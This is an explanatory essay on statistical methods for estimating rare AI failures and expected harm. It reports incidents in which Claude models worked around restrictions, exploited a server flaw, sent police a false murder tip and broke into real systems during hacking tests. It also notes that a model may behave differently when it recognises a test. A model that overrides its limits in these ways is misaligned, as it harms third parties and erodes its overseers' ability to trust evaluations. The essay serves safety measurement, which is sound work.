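The average failure rate halves while the expected harm rises from 12 cents to 41 cents per conversation. This could happen if the company had trained the new model to be more persistent, which might help it finish ordinary tasks but also make it more likely to work around a safeguard. A random sample of a million conversations from each model would clearly show the lower failure rate. It would probably not establish the increase in expected harm, since a difference between one high-stakes failure and four could easily be due to chance.

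Harm can also rise even if the model's chance of failure stays the same in every context. If people start to trust the model and bring it five times as many high-stakes problems, P(x) rises for those contexts. If a company lets an agent edit a live database instead of a copy, c(x) rises because the same wrong command now destroys real data.

A simple average assumes that all costs are equal, which is nearly always wrong for high-stakes use. Costs are hard to estimate, and some people will object to putting a price on an injury or a death, but even rough costs can show how little a sample with no failures rules out. If the worst failure would cost $1 billion, a million sampled conversations without a failure still leave open an expected harm of up to $3,000 per conversation. Nobody would believe a figure that high, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside the sample.

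### Situations missing from past use

If a context has never occurred, its share of past use, P₀(x), is zero, so no sample of past use can include it, however large. Suppose a company lets its chat model make bank payments starting on Monday. The logs up to Sunday contain no payments, so a billion old conversations would tell us no more than a thousand about how often the model pays the wrong person. The rule of three would still give a bound, but only on the failure rate in the old mix of contexts.

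Replaying the old conversations with the payment tool switched on might show, for example, that when a user asks for a comparison of phone contracts, the new model signs up for one without asking. But people who know that a model can make payments will make requests that nobody made before, such as asking it to pay the rent every month or to settle a dead parent's debts. Williams and colleagues warn that if old conversations don't bring out the risks of a new ability, even sampling the riskiest ones more heavily won't be enough.

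Replaying old requests can reveal new faults that ordinary requests trigger, such as calculator hacking, but it can't be relied on to reveal faults that depend on something users couldn't previously ask for or the model couldn't previously do.

### What Claude did during Anthropic's own tests

Serious failures can also happen outside user traffic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

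In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), it reached a Philadelphia police site on 18 July and filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but not from filling in and sending forms. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed it had never reached investigators.

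Anthropic considers the cases it has found so far to have had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for a tip that nobody acted on, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The low impact was partly luck, so the actual harm in this case is a poor estimate of c(x).

None of these actions would have appeared in a random sample of customers' conversations, because they happened in Anthropic's evaluations and internal work. A company that reported behaviour rates only for its customers' traffic could give accurate figures and still leave out these actions. Nor can we calculate a behaviour rate from these cases alone, because we would also need to know how many times Claude had a similar opportunity and didn't take it.

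*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects the public but makes the evaluations less like real use, in which agents visit live websites. Until Anthropic restores access, it will have to learn about Claude bypassing site limits from simulated websites or from customers.

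### Finding failures by chance

Misbehaviour may be both rare and varied, in which case sampling tasks uniformly is unlikely to find enough of it. Some AI safety researchers also argue that people now discover much of the worst behaviour by accident, while testing for something else, and might not discover it before it does serious damage. These researchers want to study models as ethologists study animals, by collecting examples of behaviour in natural settings and then experimenting to find its causes.

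Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which it came across in August while gathering material for the evaluator METR.

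Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. If each incident occupied a single transcript, a random sample of 141,000 from the 481 million would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The targeted scan of the same size found three because Anthropic already knew what kind of transcript to look for. It missed the fourth because Anthropic's list of those transcripts was incomplete.

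The ethological approach would use such incidents as starting points. A researcher forms a hypothesis about what led to the behaviour, changes one feature of the situation and runs it again. Anthropic did something similar with one of its transcripts, adding stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking them, even though it recognised that real harm was now more likely. So a mistaken belief that the systems weren't real can't fully explain its behaviour. A random sample of ordinary conversations, however large, could not have tested that explanation.

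Anthropic believes the misbehaviour in these four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but it depends on P(x), which companies can change by selling the model to security firms. Milder forms of the same tendency may also be more widespread. Anthropic says most of the actions in its October report were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that uses a link shortener to get past a limit may be showing, in a harmless setting, the same habit that leads another to break into a server. If so, the milder cases could provide an early warning, and they may be common enough for a random sample to measure. Nobody yet knows how reliably the frequency of the mild behaviour predicts that of the severe behaviour.

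A good reply to the ethologists' objection is that someone designing a test must first think of the failure, whereas a random sample can contain failures nobody imagined. Calculator hacking is the clearest example. Random sampling is therefore better at finding unexpected but fairly common failures, while a deliberate search is better at finding rare ones that someone has thought of.

Few users send an agent to a police tip form, and few evaluators would have thought to test whether it would invent a witness. The false murder tip occurred in a random sample of web pages rather than conversations, so the police site's chance of selection didn't depend on how often Claude's users went there. The drawback was that Claude was acting on the real page, so the police received the tip.

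## Sampling rare cases more heavily and correcting for it

When the failures that matter most occur in a tiny share of use, nearly all the cases in a uniform sample come from the rest. Investigators can sample that share more heavily, as long as they correct for it when they calculate the rate. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of deployment simulation could do this. To make the correction, investigators need to know how much the design raised each case's chance of selection, which is often the hard part.

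### Grading every high-stakes conversation

Suppose a company has logs of 250 million conversations, of which 5,000 are high-stakes, and its model fails in 100 (2%) of the high-stakes ones. A uniform sample of a million conversations would contain about 20 high-stakes ones and, on average, 0.4 failures among them. If the company can pick out all 5,000 and grade them, it will find all 100 failures while grading 1/200 as many conversations.

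This is an example of stratified sampling, in which the investigator divides the frame into groups, samples them at different rates and weights the results back. The estimated overall rate is

Σ (N(g)/N) r(g)

where N is the number of conversations in the frame, N(g) is the number in group g, and r(g) is the failure rate among those sampled from the group. Put another way, each sampled conversation stands for N(g)/n(g) conversations, where n(g) is the number sampled from its group.

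Suppose the investigator also grades 100,000 of the other conversations and finds no severe failures. Each high-stakes conversation then counts once, and each of the others counts about 2,500 times. The estimated rate of severe failures is 100 in 250 million, or 0.4 per million. Without the weights, the estimate would be 100 in 105,000, or 952 per million, which is more than 2,000 times too high.

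The overall rate is still very uncertain. By the rule of three, even with no severe failures in 100,000 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean up to 7,500 severe failures in the rest of the traffic. The investigator has measured the model's failure rate in high-stakes use precisely but has learned much less about severe failures elsewhere.

How heavily to sample a group depends on what the investigator wants to estimate. The most precise overall estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within it. If 1% of ordinary conversations contain some failure, however minor, the best sample of 100,000 for estimating the overall failure rate would include only about three high-stakes conversations. A uniform sample would include two, so it would work almost as well. But if an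 ordinary failure costs $1 and a high-stakes one costs $100,000, the best sample for estimating expected harm would be about 74% high-stakes. Only 5,000 such conversations exist, so the investigator should grade them all.

### When the filter misses some

It's easy to sample a rare group more heavily when the sampling frame identifies its members. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* calls it a major challenge otherwise. Conversation logs seldom label which conversations are high-stakes, so a company would have to run an automatic filter over all 250 million to find them.

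Suppose the filter finds 4,000 of 5,000 high-stakes conversations, including 80 of the 100 failures. The other 1,000 conversations, with 20 failures, stay in the ordinary traffic. A sample of 100,000 from that traffic has about a 1 in 125 chance of including any of the 20, so the estimate will almost always be 80 failures instead of 100. When the sample does include a missed failure, that failure counts 2,500 times, and the estimate jumps to 2,580. The estimate is correct on average over many attempts, but any single attempt is unlikely to be close.

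The filter may also miss the conversations in which the model does worst. If nothing in a question about tablets suggests that a child has swallowed them, the filter and the model could both miss the danger. Suppose the model fails in 10% of the 1,000 high-stakes conversations the filter missed and 2% of the 4,000 it caught. The true failure rate in high-stakes use is then 3.6%, but an investigator who sees only the conversations the filter caught will report 2%.

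False alarms are less of a problem because a second, more careful check can remove them. If the filter wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, it would add about 25,000 false alarms to the 4,000 real cases. Without the second check, the failure rate would appear to be 0.28% instead of 2%.

Heavier sampling can still be worthwhile when the filter is inaccurate. *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata* (Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues, 2021) examines a survey on patients' trust in the healthcare system that used medical records to select more people from ethnic minorities. Only 53% of the respondents recorded as Hispanic described themselves that way. Simulations with similar errors compared a sample of 500 people from each of five recorded groups with a simple random sample of 2,500. The heavier sampling reduced the standard error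 by about two thirds for Asian patients, who made up 1% of the simulated population.

The weights mattered most when errors in the records were related to the answers people gave. In that case, ignoring the weights biased the results, and using them removed nearly all the bias. A filter that reads the model's replies could cause the same problem, because it may be more likely to flag a high-stakes conversation when the reply is alarming. Each conversation's weight has to come from the group the filter put it in, even if a person later decides it belonged in the other one, because the filter's label determined its chance of selection.

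### Recording triggered by an event

A company can also have its software save a full record whenever a defined event occurs, such as an agent making a payment or deleting data. Event-based ESM is similar, but participants have to notice and report the event themselves. *The Experience Sampling Method in Monitoring Social Interactions Among Children and Adolescents* cites advice to keep this design for very rare events because it is more demanding for participants. It also points out that without a report, the researcher can't tell whether nothing happened or the participant didn't respond.

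People may not log every meal, just as they may not log every unpleasant sound or smell. *Occurrence of and Reasons for “Missing Events” in Mobile Dietary Assessments* describes three studies in which 183 participants logged their meals and snacks. In two of them, people logged on average 3.8 and 5.3 fewer meals and snacks than the researchers expected from social norms. In the third, the number logged matched the expected total of 32. Nobody knows how many times the participants actually ate, so some of the missing meals may never have happened.

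Software records events reliably, but only those it has a rule for. If an agent should have warned a user about a fraudulent invoice but didn't, there may be no event to trigger a record.

A count of recorded failures also needs a denominator. Suppose a company records 30 wrong payments in January and 60 in February. If the agent made 3,000 payments in January and 12,000 in February, its failure rate halved, from 1% to 0.5%. To calculate this, the software has to at least count every payment.

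The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the type of failure. For payments to the wrong person, it is the number of payments. For payments without permission, it should also include tasks in which the agent could have paid without permission but didn't. Those tasks are harder to count because the agent made no payment.

Researchers can combine event reports with ordinary sampling. *Intensive Longitudinal Methods Among Adults With Breast or Lung Cancer* reviewed 41 studies, six of which did this. In one, patients received a prompt when a physical measure of stress crossed a threshold. *Design decisions and data completeness for experience sampling methods used in psychosis* calls such combinations hybrid designs. For a deployed model, a hybrid design could record every payment and a small uniform sample of everything else. That sample might include failures that would not trigger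 a report.

### Importance sampling

Event triggers and filters still depend on the failures that users happen to encounter. Importance sampling instead draws from a process that produces the behaviour more often than the deployed model does. The investigator multiplies each result by a weight, which is its true probability divided by its probability under the sampling process. If f(y) is the true probability of output y, g(y) is its probability under the sampling process, and h(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n draws is

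(1/n) Σ h(y) f(y)/g(y)

In this invented example, a model makes two kinds of mistake when it answers a question about a drug dose. It misplaces the decimal point once in 10,000 answers and confuses two drugs once in 1,000, so its failure rate is 0.11%. We treat each mistake as a single possible output and compare two sampling processes.

| Mistake | True chance | Chance in process A | Weight in A | Chance in process B | Weight in B |
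|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decimal point | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001 | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Confused drugs | 0.1% | 40% | 0.0025 | 0.001% | 100 |

In 1,000 draws, process A should produce about 100 decimal mistakes and 400 drug mix-ups. Their weights add up to 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, and dividing by the 1,000 draws gives 0.11%, the correct rate. An ordinary sample of 1,000 answers would contain about one mistake.

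Process B produces mistakes as often, but nearly all of them are decimal mistakes. In about 99 of 100 attempts, 1,000 draws will contain no confused drugs, and the estimate will be about 0.01%, which is 11 times too low. In the other attempt, a single confused drug with a weight of 100 will raise the estimate to about 10%, which is 91 times too high. As with the leaky filter, the estimates are correct on average, but each one is too far off to be useful.

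Statisticians often check for this problem by calculating the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. When a confused drug appears in process B, about 500 failures have an effective sample size of one, because a single weight dominates. When none appears, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is about 500, so the check gives its best result in the attempts that missed the more common mistake.

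### Rare answers to one prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model will give a rare, harmful answer to a fixed prompt. The method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because it draws samples from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often.

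The researchers first sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, an automatic judge rated that answer harmful for 1.6% of requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, the judge found at least one harmful answer for 74%. Some of this rise is probably due to false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

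Importance sampling gave similar probability estimates to ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, those would contain only one failure on average, so the comparison is a weak check on the rarest cases.

The wording of a request could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request, none of them meant to get past the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst version. The method measures this chance, p(x), for one prompt. To get the rate in real use, an investigator would also need to know how often people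 send each version.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also study rare outputs to a fixed prompt, but they sample only from the original model. Their software starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups similar unfinished answers, then copies answers in groups with few and drops some from groups with many, keeping each group's total weight the same.

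Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look dangerous. The software could replace those two with 50 copies that share their combined weight of 0.02, and keep 50 of the other 98 with a combined weight of 0.98. Half the remaining effort then goes to the dangerous-looking answers, but they still count for only 2% of the total. The estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor, though a good grouping makes it more precise. Grouping answers by the model's internal activity gave the best results, but it also requires access to the model's internals.

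In one test, researchers estimated how often a very small model would write something toxic when continuing a children's story. A reference sample of about a million continuations gave a rate of 1.24 per 100,000, based on about 13 cases. The researchers then ran several methods 40 times each, with 14,336 samples per run. One of the better versions of weighted ensemble sampling averaged 1.29 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 2.00 between runs. The method of Angell and colleagues averaged 1.67 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 3.72.

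Ordinary sampling would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 with the same number of samples. Weighted ensemble sampling was therefore about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples, while importance sampling was less precise than ordinary sampling in this test. A single run of either method was unreliable, and even the averages over 40 runs are too imprecise to show which was closer to the truth.

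Samples from the original model remain usable if the definition of a failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, they could reuse these samples with errors of at most 14%. Reusing the samples from importance sampling gave errors of up to 58%, because importance sampling had concentrated on stories that were toxic under the original definition.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure how often a failure occurs in altered versions of a model, where it is common, then extrapolate to estimate its rate in the real model. The method needs the model from both before and after safety training, with the probability each version gives every possible next token. In one example, the researchers had trained a model to avoid a security mistake when writing code. Each version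 usually made no such mistake in two thousand attempts, so ordinary sampling couldn't show whether the training had helped.

Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method could estimate probabilities as low as about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled outputs. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried reweighting the same outputs by importance sampling. This was more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way, but was sometimes far off for longer code that could fail in several. This can happen when, as in the drug example, the altered model rarely makes one of the mistakes that the real model makes.

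In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such sampling processes match a model's real failures. They collected a billion answers from a small model and labelled them for simple behaviours, such as using a profane word. Across 21 tasks, no method they tried was accurate while using little computation. Methods that needed little computation, such as giving the model special instructions, kept producing failures unlike the real ones even when the researchers used more computation. The more accurate methods involved training a model on real failures, which the researchers first had to find by sampling the original model many times.

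### Rare prompts

A model can also answer each prompt the same way every time and fail only on a few unusual prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They generated random prompts and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's most likely next token. They ran about four billion prompts to check the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. When limited to 65,536 runs, importance sampling estimated these probabilities more accurately than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

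If importance sampling finds no prompt that triggers the behaviour, its estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that this often happens with the rarest behaviours. They argue that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while someone with few people to investigate alarms may prefer one with less bias in either direction.

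These methods require access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the responses, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model. The researchers mainly measured how often a model's answer would run past 20,000 tokens, which wastes money and computing power.

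The method reaches a rare event in steps. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and finds the length that a tenth of the answers exceed. It then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still produce answers above that length. A tenth of the new answers set the next, higher threshold, and so on. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the answers in the last step exceeded 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore

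0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 prompts, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer.

The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, but GPT-5.4 may not be 39 times as likely to ramble in ordinary use. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. The prompts were also artificial strings of 40 tokens, and the result can depend heavily on how they are generated. One Nvidia model exceeded the limit on 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.93% from another, a difference of nearly 60 times. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate rates in deployment.

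### Forecasting from the worst cases in a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from the worst prompts in a much smaller sample. They convert each sampled prompt's elicitation probability, p (its chance of producing the behaviour), to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of prompts with a score of at least ψ, and a and b are the values that make the line fit best. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small results, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast of the worst prompt among n.

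Suppose about one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts are ten times as rare. If the line stays straight, it falls by another third with each further tenfold step, to about 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, even though the worst of the first 1,000 produced the behaviour only once in 10,000 tries.

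The researchers tested the method on prompts that another model had written to request dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were so large that the average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Fitting a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores gave an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the worst ten.

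For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling complete answers. In a smaller test with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the estimates were off by an average factor of only 1.5.

The forecast assumes that the sample and the deployment contain the same mix of prompts. That assumption will fail as people learn from failed attempts to get past a safeguard and as users find new uses for a model. The tests were also far smaller than a real service. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend holds at that scale.

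Forecasting the risk from the worst prompt can also miss risk that is spread across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst prompt looks very safe, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk separately.

Angell and colleagues used their own estimates for a similar forecast. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and accurately predicted the worst cases in the larger part from the other 30%. This was a much easier test because the larger part was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one, and versions of the same request could appear in both.

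### Deliberate tests of severe cases

If a severe failure is too rare to sample, or depends on a situation nobody has met yet, an evaluator can construct the situation. For example, they could give an agent a simulated company database with no working backup, ask it to free disk space, and record whether it deletes the only copy of the accounts. If the agent deletes it in 30 of 50 runs, the model can fail this way, and p(x) in this situation is about 60%.

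The 50 test runs give no information about P(x), the share of real use in which the situation arises. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a situation that arose once in a million conversations would lead to about 60 such failures a day. If it arose once in 10 billion, there would be about one failure every five and a half months.

Searching for prompts that make a model fail doesn't show how often it fails in real use either. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss ones that do occur because it tries the wrong prompts.

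Sometimes a single example justifies action. Xun and colleagues mention OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while being tested on a cybersecurity benchmark. A company doesn't need to know how often that would happen before it restricts what such models can access.

If the situation has already occurred in real use, an investigator can search the logs to estimate P(x), how often it occurs, and run constructed tests to estimate p(x), how often the model fails when it does. Suppose a search of 250 million agent tasks finds 500 in which the agent had permission to delete data that had no backup, and the agent fails in 60% of the constructed tests. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.2 failures per million tasks. That figure is right only if the search found all such tasks and the agent behaves the same way in the tests as in real use, which it may not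 do if it recognises that it is being tested.
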